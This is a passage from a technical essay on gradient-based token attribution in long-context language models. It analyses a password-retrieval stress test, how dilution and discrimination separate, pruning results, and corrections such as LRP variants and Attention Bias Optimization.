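At 10,000 tokens, the gradient norm assigned almost 99 per cent of its total score to the essay. Zhang and colleagues describe the results as a steep collapse in accuracy, with more than 90 per cent of the score misplaced in the longest prompts. However, the uniform baseline misplaces 99.28 per cent at that length, so a figure above 90 per cent means little without comparison to the baseline.

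A heat map of AT2 scores for one 1,000-token prompt shows much of the score on punctuation and on function words such as "the" and "of". AT2 learns how to weight attention heads, so the map doesn't show where a gradient's stray score goes. Function words and punctuation are also so common that they would get much of the total score even if it were spread evenly.

### Dilution and discrimination

Suppose that a prompt has $n$ tokens, $k$ of them relevant, and that a relevant token scores $r$ times as much as a filler token on average. The hit ratio is then

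$$h = \frac{kr}{kr + n - k}.$$

With $u = k/n$ for the uniform baseline, solving for $r$ gives

$$r = \frac{h/(1-h)}{u/(1-u)}.$$

The hit ratio can fall because $n$ grows (dilution) or because $r$ shrinks, meaning the method distinguishes relevant tokens from filler less well. For the gradient norm on Mistral-7B, $r$ is about 1.5 at 1,000 tokens and 1.6 at 10,000. If $r$ had stayed at its first value, the hit ratio would have fallen from 10.22 to 1.05 per cent, slightly below the 1.17 that Zhang and colleagues measured, so dilution accounts for the whole fall. On Qwen-14B, $r$ rose from 1.2 to 1.8 while the hit ratio dropped from 9.35 to 1.43 per cent.

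The same is true of better methods. AT2's hit ratio on Mistral-7B fell from 20.43 to 5.59 per cent between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens, but its $r$ rose from 3.3 to 8.2, which means it distinguished the relevant tokens better in the longer prompts. The hit ratio would stay at one half only if $r$ grew almost in proportion to the prompt. With 72 relevant tokens, $r$ would have to be 13 at 1,000 tokens, 138 at 10,000 and nearly 14,000 at a million.

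LLaMA-2-7B is the only model whose gradients seem to discriminate less well in longer prompts. The gradient norm's hit ratio was 53 per cent above the uniform baseline at 1,000 tokens but only 21 per cent above it at 4,000, where input × gradient was below the baseline. Dilution still explains most of the fall in the gradient norm's hit ratio. With $r$ fixed at 1.6, the ratio would have dropped from 11.49 to 2.97 per cent, compared with the measured 2.28.

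The evidence for the smaller part that remains is weak. The gradient norm's $r$ rose to 2.3 at 2,000 tokens and then fell. Zhang and colleagues averaged three runs but gave no error bars, so some of this movement may be noise. Between 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, $r$ fell for all six existing methods in their main comparison, including those that use no gradients. LLaMA-2's context window holds 4,096 tokens, so the model itself may behave differently near that limit. In a second version of the test, where the answer had several tokens, the gradient norm's $r$ was 1.1 at both 1,000 and 4,000 tokens.

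The gradient scores are therefore poor at every length and do not get steadily worse as the prompt grows. An $r$ of 1.5 is a small advantage for text that contains the answer, the question and the instructions.

### What the hit ratio leaves out

Even this small advantage may have little to do with the password. In the tokenised prompt that Zhang and colleagues print for LLaMA-2, the password sentence has 17 tokens and the question 19, so about half of the 75 relevant tokens belong to the system prompt. The system prompt is at the start and the question at the end, where gradient profiles usually peak. A map that depended only on position would therefore beat the uniform baseline, even if it gave the password no extra weight. For example, suppose that every token in a 1,000-token Mistral prompt had the same score except the final colon, which scored 35 times as much. The hit ratio would be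 about 10 per cent, which matches the measured value.

The hit ratio also doesn't show how the score is divided among the three relevant parts. A map that puts all of the score on the final colon has a hit ratio of 100 per cent, and so does one that puts it all on the instruction to keep answers short. That instruction may affect whether the answer begins directly with "Yin", but it doesn't contain the password. Ablating each part would show how much of the score it should get. Reporting the password sentence's share separately would also make the test more informative.

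The hit ratio also doesn't measure ranking. Suppose each of the 72 relevant tokens scored ten times as much as each filler token. The 72 highest-scoring tokens would be exactly the relevant ones at any prompt length, but the hit ratio would fall from 44 per cent at 1,000 tokens to 6.8 per cent at 10,000.

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu et al., 2026) instead measures the fraction of relevant tokens that rank in the top 10 per cent of all tokens by score. With a random ranking, this fraction would be about 10 per cent at any prompt length, so dilution doesn't affect the measure. But it becomes more lenient in absolute terms as the prompt grows, because the top tenth of a 10,000-token prompt contains 1,000 tokens.

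Another problem is that input × gradient scores can be negative, so positive and negative scores can cancel in the total. If the relevant tokens have a total of 5 and the filler tokens have scores of 4 and −6, the overall total is 3 and the hit ratio is 167 per cent. With absolute values, the hit ratio is 33 per cent. Zhang and colleagues state that they scaled the scores to sum to one, but they don't explain how they treated negative scores. The results for the gradient norm are easier to interpret because it is never negative.

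### Saturation and longer prompts

The stress test gives little sign that $r$ falls with length, but several mechanisms could in principle make it fall. One is saturation, which lowers $r$ only if it affects the relevant tokens more than the filler, because a factor common to all tokens cancels when the scores are scaled to sum to one. A head that gives nearly all its attention to the password could have this uneven effect.

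A longer prompt could reduce the saturation. If the attention weight $a$ on the password falls from 0.99 to 0.5, the softmax factor $a(1-a)$ rises from about 0.01 to 0.25. Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Long-Context Modeling from Context Denoising Perspective* that attention weights in long contexts are unlikely even to approach 0.5, but they don't measure how saturation changes with prompt length.

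### Attention spread over more tokens

Each new token adds a term to the softmax denominator and takes some attention from the others. Suppose the password's attention score, before the softmax, is 10 higher than that of each of $N$ filler tokens. Its attention weight is

$$a^* = \frac{e^{10}}{e^{10} + N},$$

which is 0.96 for 1,000 filler tokens, 0.69 for 10,000 and 0.02 for a million. The weight on each filler token falls by the same factor, however, so the password still receives $e^{10}$ times as much attention as any one of them. The derivative through the value pathway is proportional to the attention weight, so this pathway's contribution to $r$ doesn't change either. In this simple case, spreading attention over more tokens causes dilution but no loss of discrimination. The contrast shrinks only if the added text attracts more attention than the text already there.

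*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) tested retrieval of a code from a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", surrounded either by neutral text or by competing statements of the same form, some of which gave the same key a different code. With neutral text, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy stayed between 0.96 and 1.00 at lengths up to 32,000 tokens. With competing statements, its accuracy was 0.11 to 0.21 at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

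In five models of up to 3 billion parameters, Liu also measured the last token's attention to the correct sentence in the eight heads where that attention was strongest. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, this attention explained 35 to 58 per cent of the variance in the loss of log-probability, while prompt length explained 2 to 8 per cent. The attention fell from 0.51–0.77 without filler to 0.17–0.31 with competing statements. Statements with a different key did much less damage than those that contradicted the answer.

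These are good reasons to think competition matters more than length for retrieval. However, the evidence is correlational, because Liu did not alter the attention directly, and the experiments did not measure gradients. The results are consistent with the stress test, in which the filler doesn't compete with the password and $r$ is roughly stable for Mistral-7B. In a prompt with many similar passages, $r$ might well fall. But a contradictory passage can affect the answer, so part of the score that shifts to it from the correct passage would reflect its real effect.

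### Over-squashing

The term over-squashing comes from research on graph neural networks, which pass information along the links of a graph. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) describes how a node in these networks must compress information from an exponentially growing number of other nodes into a fixed-size vector. Similarly, the vector at a decoder's last position must represent everything in the prompt that matters for the next token.

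Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, prove an upper bound on how sensitive this final vector $y_n$ is to the embedding at position $i$. In the notation used above, with $p_0 = i$ and $p_H = n$, it is

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial y_n}{\partial x_i} \right\rVert \le C \sum_{i \le p_1 \le \dots \le p_{H-1} \le n}\; \prod_{l=1}^{H} \left( \frac{a^{(l)}_{p_l p_{l-1}}}{\beta_l} + \delta_{p_l p_{l-1}} \right).$$

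The constant $\beta_l$ represents the effect of normalisation, $\delta$ the residual connection, and $C$ the rest of the network. The right-hand side is a sum over the same paths as attention rollout. Barbero and colleagues derive the bound by treating attention weights as independent of the input, which removes the score pathway. The bound allows late tokens with few paths to have little influence, but it does not measure their actual influence, and the true gradient can be far below it.

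The bound doesn't explain why a password's score should fall relative to the filler around it. Neighbouring tokens have almost the same number of paths, so any difference must come from their attention weights. As the number of paths grows, influence moves towards the first tokens, which in the stress test belong to the system prompt. This over-squashing could therefore raise the hit ratio while making the password itself harder to pick out from the scores.

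The experiments in the 2024 paper concern what models can do rather than their gradients. When asked to copy the last digit of a sequence of ones that ended in a zero, Gemini 1.5 began to answer "one" at about 300 digits. Copying a zero from the start of the sequence was easier. In Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues compared the final vectors for two sequences of ones that differed by a single digit. By about 50 digits, the difference between the vectors was close to the smallest that the model's number format can represent. More varied digits delayed this convergence, and adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors apart.

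If two prompts produce the same final vector, the model can't respond to the difference between them, so a gradient near zero is accurate. But in the stress test, Zhang and colleagues kept only prompts that the model answered correctly, so enough information about the password had reached the last position. Over-squashing plausibly limits how well models use long prompts, but there is no direct evidence that it causes the misplaced gradient scores.

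### Many small scores

The stress test's results directly support one mechanism, which is that small scores accumulate. Gradient norms can't cancel each other out, so the scores of thousands of nearly irrelevant tokens add up to a large total. Zhang and colleagues similarly warn that small estimation errors can accumulate and distort an attribution. They also suggest that the linear approximations behind gradients accumulate errors in deep networks. This could help explain why $r$ is low at every length, but it doesn't by itself explain changes with length, because a model has the same number of layers for short and long prompts.

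Signed scores add up more slowly than absolute scores because they partly cancel. Suppose each of 9,928 filler tokens has a score of 0.01 with an independent random sign, and the relevant tokens' scores total 10. The absolute filler scores add up to about 99, so the relevant tokens have only 9 per cent of the total. The signed filler scores typically add up to only about 1 in magnitude. A signed total for each passage can therefore be useful even when a map of absolute token scores looks like noise. The signs in a real prompt are not independent, so the scores will usually cancel less completely.

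Noise also affects ranking as the prompt grows, but much more slowly than it affects the hit ratio. If filler scores follow a normal distribution, the highest one is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean among 1,000 tokens, 3.9 among 10,000 and 4.9 among a million. A relevant token 4.5 standard deviations above the mean would usually rank first among 10,000 tokens but not among a million. Liu describes a similar theoretical result for attention, in which the margin of the relevant text must grow with $\sqrt{\log N}$. Gradient norms often have more extreme values than a normal distribution, which would make the problem worse.

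*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that noise can also accumulate across the response when a method attributes several generated tokens in turn. This depends on the length of the output rather than the prompt. In the stress test, longer answers had an inconsistent effect. On Mistral-7B, they lowered the gradient norm's hit ratio from 10.22 to 9.28 per cent at 1,000 tokens but raised it from 1.17 to 1.75 per cent at 10,000.

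### Removing the lowest-scoring tokens

Zhang and colleagues also ran a test that depends only on how the scores rank the tokens. They removed the lowest-scoring tokens from each prompt in 2WikiMQA, a LongBench question-answering dataset, and measured how often the model still answered correctly. The results below are for Qwen3-14B. Token Distribution Dynamics (TDD) scores tokens by projecting the model's internal vectors onto its vocabulary, and AtMan suppresses the attention a token receives and measures the effect.

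| Accuracy (%) after removing | 10% | 50% | 90% | 95% | 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform baseline | 59.0 | 45.5 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient norm | 80.5 | 79.6 | 41.0 | 10.1 | 4.2 |
| Input × gradient | 80.2 | 79.3 | 41.2 | 9.8 | 3.8 |
| TDD | 78.4 | 77.3 | 39.1 | 9.1 | 3.5 |
| AtMan | 81.8 | 80.9 | 54.1 | 34.1 | 9.1 |
| AT2 | 82.1 | 81.2 | 56.0 | 36.2 | 9.5 |

With half of the tokens removed, the gradient norm was within two percentage points of AT2, the best existing method. With 95 per cent removed, it was 26 points behind. To do well at 50 per cent, a method only has to score most of the necessary tokens above the median, but at 95 per cent it has to score them in the top 5 per cent. Gradients therefore seem able to identify much of the text that a model doesn't need, but they are much less reliable at finding the small part it does need. Qwen3-8B and a 24-billion-parameter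 Mistral model showed the same pattern.

TDD had a higher hit ratio than the gradient norm for every model and length in the stress test. In the pruning test, however, TDD gave lower accuracy than the gradient norm for all three models whenever half or more of the tokens were removed. The tests use different tasks and models, but a method's hit ratio is evidently not a good guide to whether its top tokens are enough for an answer.

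The large gap between gradients and the uniform baseline may partly reflect token position. After 10 per cent of tokens were removed, accuracy was 59.0 per cent with uniform scores and about 80 per cent with the gradient methods. If the pruning could delete words from the question or instructions, a method that simply favoured the end of the prompt would keep the question and gain a large advantage. Comparing the gradient methods with a baseline that always kept the question and removed other tokens at random would show how much of their success comes from identifying relevant content.

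How tokens are removed can also affect accuracy. When Liu hid neutral filler from attention but kept the other tokens at their original positions, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell by 46 percentage points at 32,000 tokens. The same filler didn't reduce accuracy when the model could attend to it. Pruning that leaves such gaps between positions could lower every method's accuracy, although it wouldn't readily explain why gradients fall so far behind AT2.

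### Evidence that gradients can find relevant tokens

Tang and colleagues got more favourable results in their context-denoising experiments. They hid three or four supporting facts about people and objects in contexts of up to 64,000 tokens, along with misleading facts, irrelevant documents and a few emojis. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to combine the supporting facts to answer a question, such as where an apple had been before someone dropped it.

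They compared attention with what they call an integrated gradient score. Despite the name, it doesn't average gradients along a path from a baseline. For each attention weight, it multiplies the weight by the absolute gradient of the loss with respect to that weight:

$$S_{ij} = a_{ij} \left| \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_{ij}} \right|.$$

Tang and colleagues averaged this score over the tokens of each type. The supporting and misleading facts, which they call critical tokens, scored much higher than the irrelevant text, whether or not the model answered correctly. The attention measure, by contrast, assigned about 0.7 of its normalised total to irrelevant documents. The high scores for critical tokens are compatible with the low hit ratios in the stress test, because adding irrelevant tokens doesn't dilute a per-token average. The average therefore measures something close to $r$.

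The score requires the attention weights and their gradients for every layer, and eight large graphics cards could compute it for at most 12,000 tokens. For longer prompts, Tang and colleagues replaced it with the ordinary gradient norm at the embeddings. They justify the replacement with a derivation that covers a single attention layer and omits the value pathway, so it doesn't establish that the two scores agree in a full model. In their direct test of the replacement, the 30 tokens with the highest gradient norms included more critical tokens and fewer irrelevant ones than the 30 with the highest attention scores.

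That is evidence that a plain gradient can rank relevant tokens highly in a long context, but the hit ratio can still be tiny. If 30 critical tokens in a 64,000-token prompt each scored 20 times as much as a filler token, they would take the top 30 places but receive only 0.9 per cent of the total score.

The result doesn't show that gradients can separate the evidence from similar text, because the test counts misleading facts as correct detections. The test also uses the gradient of the loss on the correct answer, even when the model gives a different one. A high score then shows what text could affect the correct answer, but that may not be the text that led the model to its own answer. Finally, the inserted facts interrupt the surrounding documents, and Chowdhury found that gradients spike where the content changes abruptly, so the interruption may explain some of the high scores. The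 emojis are equally out of place but scored low, which suggests that abruptness isn't the whole explanation.

Tang and colleagues then subtracted the gradients of low-scoring tokens from their embeddings, and attention to the critical tokens rose about tenfold. They interpret the subtraction as removing noise. But subtracting the gradient of a loss also tends to lower that loss, which favours the correct answer. Attention to the critical tokens might therefore rise even if the method had misidentified some of the noise.

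*LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) made a second comparison, using models that rate other models' answers. The gradient-based score was again high for critical tokens, while attention was often on irrelevant text. This result adds little independent support because the two papers share several authors and use nearly the same score. *LongRM* also gives no prompt length for this comparison, although its main benchmark extends to 128,000 tokens.

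### Beyond 10,000 tokens

The longest prompts in the stress test fill 1 per cent of a million-token context window. Rizwan and colleagues report a similar gap for tests of attention, which had stopped at 128,000 tokens although models with million-token windows already existed. Among tests of gradients, Tang and colleagues' comparison of the top 30 tokens uses the longest contexts, up to 64,000 tokens. But it combines contexts of different lengths, so it can't show whether the ranking was worse at 64,000 tokens than at 4,000.

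Computational limits alone don't explain the lack of longer tests. In their training experiments, Tang and colleagues calculated embedding gradients for texts of up to 128,000 tokens and used them to decide which embeddings to alter. They did not report how accurately the gradients identified relevant tokens at each length.

If $r$ remained at 1.6, the dilution formula would predict a hit ratio of about 0.012 per cent for a million-token prompt with 72 relevant tokens. Whether $r$ would remain at 1.6 is unknown, and it may depend more on how closely the rest of the prompt resembles the relevant passage than on the number of tokens. A useful test would vary similarity and length separately and report both $r$ and the rank of the password sentence at each length.

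## Corrections to gradient scores

The simplest correction is to delete scores that are unlikely to be meaningful. Arora and colleagues do this with the BOS token. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) extends the practice to a short list of structural tokens in Llama 3.1 and 3.2, including the markers around a chat turn's header and the marker that ends the turn. It keeps the scores of common function words and punctuation because they may still reflect how the model reasons.

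Deleting the BOS score takes no extra computation and removes the part of the primacy bias that falls on that token. It doesn't make the password easier to find, because rescaling raises all the remaining scores by the same factor. If BOS has 0.60 of the total score and the password sentence has 0.02, the sentence rises to 0.05, but every filler token's score also rises by a factor of 2.5. Deleting a turn marker's score can also hide a real effect, since the marker identifies the speaker. When the sink is an ordinary first word, deleting its score also discards whatever its meaning contributed.

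### Dividing by the usual score

A broader correction divides each token's share of the score by the average share at its position, taken from the positional profile. Suppose the last token of a prompt has a share of 0.40, where the average is 0.50, and a token in the middle has a share of 0.06, where the average is 0.02. The corrected scores are 0.40/0.50 = 0.8 for the last token and 0.06/0.02 = 3 for the middle token. The middle token now ranks higher because its share is unusually large for its position.

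Dividing by the average profile helps a reader who wants to know what is unusual about a prompt, but it also removes real positional dependence. In the earlier example, the model relied on the password sentence twice as much near the end of the prompt as in the middle. If an accurate attribution gives the sentence scores in that ratio, and the average profile is also twice as high near the end, the sentence has the same score at both positions after division.

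The loss could be large, because the blank-out test by Herasimchyk and colleagues suggests that most of the broad shape is not specific to gradients. Dividing by the ratio of the gradient profile to the blank-out profile would be more selective, but it requires a forward pass for every position in every calibration text, or 256,000 passes for 1,000 texts of 256 tokens.

Dividing a map by a positional profile requires a profile from the same model, prompt length and output. The profile changes slowly across the middle of a long prompt, so division scales the password sentence and the filler beside it by almost the same amount, and the contrast between them stays as weak as before.

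This correction appears to be untested on gradient maps. The closest tests subtract a baseline from attention scores. *Found in the Middle* (2024) subtracts the attention that a dummy document receives from the attention that a real document receives in the same place. When the relevant document was in the middle of the prompt, ranking whole documents by raw attention put it in the top three in 36 per cent of cases in one setting and 21 per cent in another. Subtracting the baseline raised these figures to 74 and 68 per cent.

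Karypis, Rajaby Faghihi and colleagues (2026), in *How Calibration Content Shapes Attention-Based Reranking*, tested a similar method that subtracts the attention scores obtained when the query is replaced with "N/A". They shuffled the documents and measured how well the rankings agreed, using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For Llama-3.1-8B on one dataset, subtraction raised $\tau$ from 0.25 to 0.43. Ignoring ties, the share of document pairs ranked in the same order rose from 63 to 71 per cent, so much of the order sensitivity remained.

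Karypis and colleagues also show that subtracting a baseline can remove the signal. In one task, each query came with a long description of the user and their needs. The "N/A" prompt kept this description, so its attention scores already reflected which documents were relevant. Subtracting them lowered Llama-3.1-8B's ranking quality from 0.68 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the baseline prompt left out the description as well, quality rose to 0.81.

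A gradient profile could have the same fault. A profile averaged over password prompts, which all end with the question, would include the question's real importance, and dividing by that profile would make the question look unremarkable. Averaging over unrelated texts avoids this problem, but the profile would still include any real tendency of the model to rely more on recent text.

### Changing the target

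Instead of altering the scores afterwards, Liu and colleagues change the output that they differentiate. Let $y$ be the final internal vector at the last position, after normalisation, and let $J_t = \partial y / \partial x_t$ be its matrix of derivatives with respect to the embedding at position $t$. Each of their three scores has the form

$$\lVert v^\top J_t \rVert_2,$$

where the vector $v$ picks out a property of the prediction. As with the plain gradient norm, one backward pass is enough.

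For the Semantic score, $v$ is the row of the output matrix $W$ for a chosen token, such as "Yin". The score is then the gradient norm of that token's logit. In one example, with a prompt containing an instruction about behaviour, the score linked the prediction "truthful" most strongly to the word "deceive".

The Fisher score covers the whole distribution over next tokens. If $p$ is the vector of probabilities, the Fisher information matrix

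$$F = W^\top \left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p p^\top\right) W$$

measures how much the distribution changes when $y$ moves a little in any direction. The Fisher score uses the direction of greatest change, the leading eigenvector of $F$, as $v$.

The case of two plausible tokens shows how this differs from the Semantic score. If their rows in $W$ are $w_a$ and $w_b$, and the first has probability $p_a$, then

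$$F = p_a(1-p_a)(w_a - w_b)(w_a - w_b)^\top,$$

so $v$ points along $w_a - w_b$. The Fisher score is then proportional to the gradient norm of the difference between the two logits. Text that raises the logits of "Yin" and "Vin" by the same amount doesn't change their probabilities. It adds to the Semantic score for "Yin" but not to the Fisher score.

The Temperature score differentiates the length of $y$, which controls the model's confidence, so $v = y/\lVert y \rVert$. Liu and colleagues recommend this score for continuing series of numbers, where the prediction is often a bell-shaped distribution over about 20 tokens and the correct value is one of them. However, they measure $y$ after the final normalisation, which fixes its length apart from the effect of the learned factors $\gamma$. If these factors were all equal, the length would be constant and every Temperature score would be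 zero.

Liu and colleagues tested the scores on six models with 1,000 passages per task. The tasks were to predict the last word of a story (LAMBADA) and the last word of a German-to-English translation. The table gives the ablation score described earlier, first for stories and then for translations. More negative scores are better, and random rankings scored between −0.18 and −0.42. The input × gradient column uses the length of the entrywise product instead of the usual dot product.

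| Stories / translations | Integrated gradients | Input × gradient | Semantic | Fisher | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −1.10 / −0.93 | −1.28 / −1.04 | −1.30 / −1.06 | −1.32 / −1.08 | −1.32 / −1.09 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.67 / −0.58 | −1.12 / −0.77 | −1.16 / −0.78 | −1.17 / −0.80 | −1.17 / −0.76 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −1.71 / −1.35 | −1.72 / −1.35 | −1.68 / −1.24 | −1.77 / −1.38 | −1.86 / −1.38 |
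| Qwen2.5 3B | −1.39 / −1.11 | −1.39 / −1.11 | −1.34 / −1.01 | −1.41 / −1.15 | −1.55 / −1.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −0.64 / −0.91 | −1.56 / −1.36 | −1.64 / −1.30 | −1.67 / −1.39 | −1.66 / −1.29 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −1.43 / −1.20 | −1.70 / −1.17 | −1.78 / −1.06 | −1.81 / −1.20 | −1.78 / −0.99 |

The Fisher score beat the Semantic score in all twelve comparisons, by 0.01 to 0.14. This is surprising because the test measures the probability of the correct word, which only the Semantic score takes into account. The Temperature score was less reliable. It was the best on Qwen2.5 3B but the worst of the five on Gemma 3 4B's translations, where integrated gradients tied with the Fisher score. Liu and colleagues suggest that Gemma's mixture of local and global attention layers may affect the methods differently.

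None of this shows that a new target reduces positional bias. In the simplified network described earlier, $J_t$ is a path weight $c_t$ times the identity matrix, so the score is $c_t \lVert v \rVert$ and every choice of $v$ gives the same positional profile. Real models depart from this, but all three scores still use the same routes from the embeddings to the last position. The benchmark also uses short passages and has no baseline that ranks tokens by position alone. Zeroing the last few embeddings probably disrupts most predictions, so a score that ranks recent tokens highly could do well without identifying the relevant words.

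### Changing the backward rules

LRP starts with the output score and passes it back through the layers. At a linear layer $z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij}$, it divides the relevance $R_j$ of each output among the inputs in proportion to their contributions:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j} R_j.$$

In a linear network, this gives exactly the leave-one-out scores. Attention is not linear, since it multiplies weights by values and computes the weights with a softmax. LRP variants differ mainly in how they handle these two steps.

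CP-LRP, which Ali and colleagues introduced in 2022, treats the attention weights as constants and sends all relevance to the values. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, splits the relevance of every product equally between its two factors, so half goes to the attention weights. To pass this half back through the softmax, it applies input × gradient to the attention scores. If $s_i$ is the score for token $i$ before the softmax and $a_i$ the resulting weight, the rule is

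$$R_{s_i} = s_i \Big( R_{a_i} - a_i \sum_k R_{a_k} \Big).$$

AttnLRP then splits this relevance equally between the query and the key.

In the two-token head from the discussion of sinks, which has weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and an output of 0.1, CP-LRP assigns the whole 0.1 to the content token. AttnLRP assigns 0.05 to the content token's value and 0.05 to its attention weight.

For these weights, the sink's attention score must be about 2.2 higher than the content token's. If the scores are 2.2 and 0, the softmax rule gives the sink's score $2.2 \times (0 - 0.9 \times 0.05) = -0.099$ and the content token's score nothing. If they are 0 and −2.2, the sink's score gets nothing and the content token's score gets −0.099. Subtracting a constant from both scores therefore moves relevance from one token to the other, even though the attention weights and the head's output stay the same.

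The total also changes, from 0.05 before the softmax to −0.099 after it. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the relevance that a bias term absorbs, since a softmax gives a nonzero output even when all its inputs are zero. The paper also shows that AttnLRP can run as an ordinary backward pass with a few modified layers. For a product, the program blocks the gradient through half of the result and then computes input × gradient. This implementation was 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original software, so its running time is close to that of a plain gradient.

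Arras and colleagues tested accuracy on about 29,000 natural sentences in which the model had to choose between a singular and a plural verb. They attributed the difference between the two verbs' logits and checked whether the verb's subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens.

| Subject in top two tokens | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.884 | 0.885 |
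| CP-LRP | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.690 | 0.747 |
| Gradient norm | 0.775 | 0.592 | 0.283 | 0.275 |
| Input × gradient | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.365 | 0.377 |
| Random | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 | 0.241 |

On the Llama models, AttnLRP found the subject about three times as often as the gradient norm did, and the gradient norm was barely better than chance. This is the strongest evidence here for changing the backward rules. It comes from single sentences, so the plain gradient is weak on short inputs too. The best method depends on the model. On GPT-2, CP-LRP beat AttnLRP, and ALTI-Logit beat both with a score of 0.867. Arras and colleagues could not explain the difference between model families.

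### Relevance for positional encodings

*Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier LRP methods lose relevance because they assign none to the positional encoding. Its position-aware LRP treats each input as a token paired with its position. For models that add a learned position vector to the token embedding, it divides the relevance of each entry in the sum between the embedding and the position vector in proportion to their values. If an embedding entry is 0.3, the position entry is 0.1 and their sum has relevance 0.8, the token gets 0.6 and the position 0.2.

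RoPE acts inside every layer, so the method collects positional relevance at every layer. It gives each position's rotation half of the relevance that reaches the rotated query and half of what reaches the rotated key. It then adds up the positive parts across layers and combines them with the token's own positive relevance. Dropping the negative parts discards any evidence that a token counted against the answer, and the final scores no longer add up to the output.

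Bakish and colleagues tested their method by masking tokens in order of relevance. For Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice questions, it raised the pruning score (higher is better) from AttnLRP's 0.354 to 0.368. Positional relevance alone scored 0.364. For next-word prediction on longer Wikipedia texts, the score rose only from 0.559 to 0.561. The positional part evidently contains useful information, but the gains are modest, especially on the longer texts.

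Despite its name, position-aware LRP does not correct positional bias, and it could strengthen recency bias. In the final layer, only the query at the last position affects the next token, so all the query's positional relevance in that layer goes to the last position, even though the vector there also contains information from earlier tokens by then. Bakish and colleagues don't report positional profiles, so the size of this effect is unknown.

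### Where LRP departs from leave-one-out

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) identifies two reasons why AttnLRP scores differ from leave-one-out, the effect of removing a token. One is that AttnLRP splits a product's score equally between its two factors, so the result depends on the order of multiplication. For example, $x_1 x_2 x_3$ with values 2, 3 and 4 has an output of 24. Computing it as $(x_1 x_2)x_3$ gives the inputs scores of 6, 6 and 12, while computing it as $x_1(x_2 x_3)$ gives them 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out gives each input 24 in both cases, because zeroing any of them makes the output zero.

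To test this in a trained network, You et al. built two small image classifiers with attention but no softmax. The classifiers had the same weights and computed the same function but multiplied the attention matrices in different orders. AttnLRP's scores for the two had a correlation of only 0.79. Standard attention has a softmax between the products, which fixes their order. The test therefore shows a weakness in the rule, but not how much error it causes in a language model.

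The other source of error is the softmax, where AttnLRP relies on a linear approximation. You et al. measured the correlation between each method's scores and leave-one-out scores in BERT, masking one token at a time. On short film-review sentences, the correlation was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP, which bypasses the softmax. Most of the improvement came from bypassing it in the middle and later layers. The advantage nearly disappeared on full-length reviews, where the correlations were 0.25 for AttnLRP and 0.26 for CP-LRP.

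Arras and colleagues found AttnLRP more accurate than CP-LRP on BERT, which seems to conflict with these results. But the two tests use different tasks and measure different things. A method can rank the verb's subject first and still give the other tokens scores that don't match the effects of removing them. Neither test covers long prompts.

CP-LRP matches leave-one-out more closely, but it treats attention weights as constants, so it gives tokens no credit for directing attention. In the Hagazin prompt, the word "Hagazin" in the question probably helps the model attend to the password sentence, and CP-LRP doesn't credit the question for that. AttnLRP can, but it does so through the softmax rule, which is a source of error.

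### Attention Bias Optimization

Zhang and colleagues propose a more elaborate repair, Attention Bias Optimization (ABO). It gives each input token $i$ a number $\alpha_i$ and adds it to that token's attention score in every head and layer. An optimiser then adjusts these biases to minimise

$$L(\alpha) = -\log p_\alpha(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(\alpha_i),$$

where $p_\alpha(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the target token $y$ with the biases in place and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. The first term rewards biases that make "Yin" more likely. The second penalises high biases, so that only tokens that help should keep them. The size of the optimised bias is the token's attribution score.

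With all biases at zero, the derivative of $\log p_\alpha$ with respect to $\alpha_i$ is the sum of the derivatives with respect to that token's attention scores across the model. ABO is therefore also a gradient method, but it follows the gradient for many steps and keeps the gradient's sign. In the two-token head, the sink's derivative was negative and the content token's was positive, so if a larger output helps the answer, ABO lowers the sink's bias and raises the content token's. With biases of −2 and +2, the content token's attention weight rises from 0.1 to 0.86, which is far too large a change for a linear approximation.

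Zhang and colleagues also tried a separate bias for every head and layer. The separate biases were no more accurate and made the optimisation less stable, so they kept one shared bias per token. The shared bias is easy to read as a score, but it can hide differences between heads. If a token helps in one head and hurts in another, the two effects partly cancel.

In the stress test, ABO had the highest hit ratio for every model and length. On Mistral-7B, it reached 45.3 per cent at 1,000 tokens and 15.4 per cent at 10,000. Its average score for relevant tokens was about 11 times its average for filler tokens in the shorter prompts and 25 times in the longer ones, compared with about 1.5 times for the gradient norm. ABO distinguishes relevant tokens much better, but at 10,000 tokens nearly 85 per cent of its total score still falls on the essay.

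In the pruning test, ABO helped most when few tokens were left. When 95 per cent of the tokens were removed, Qwen3-14B answered 51.2 per cent of questions correctly with ABO's ranking, 15 percentage points more than with AT2's and 41 more than with the gradient norm's. When half were removed, ABO's advantage over the gradient norm was only two points.

ABO's scores show which tokens would support the answer if the model attended to them more, and these are not always the tokens it used. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues took 50 mathematics problems that a model had misread and raised its attention to hand-picked words. The model then solved 45 of the problems. In one problem, the model had originally overlooked the word "remaining", but an attribution of the correct answer could still give this word a high score.

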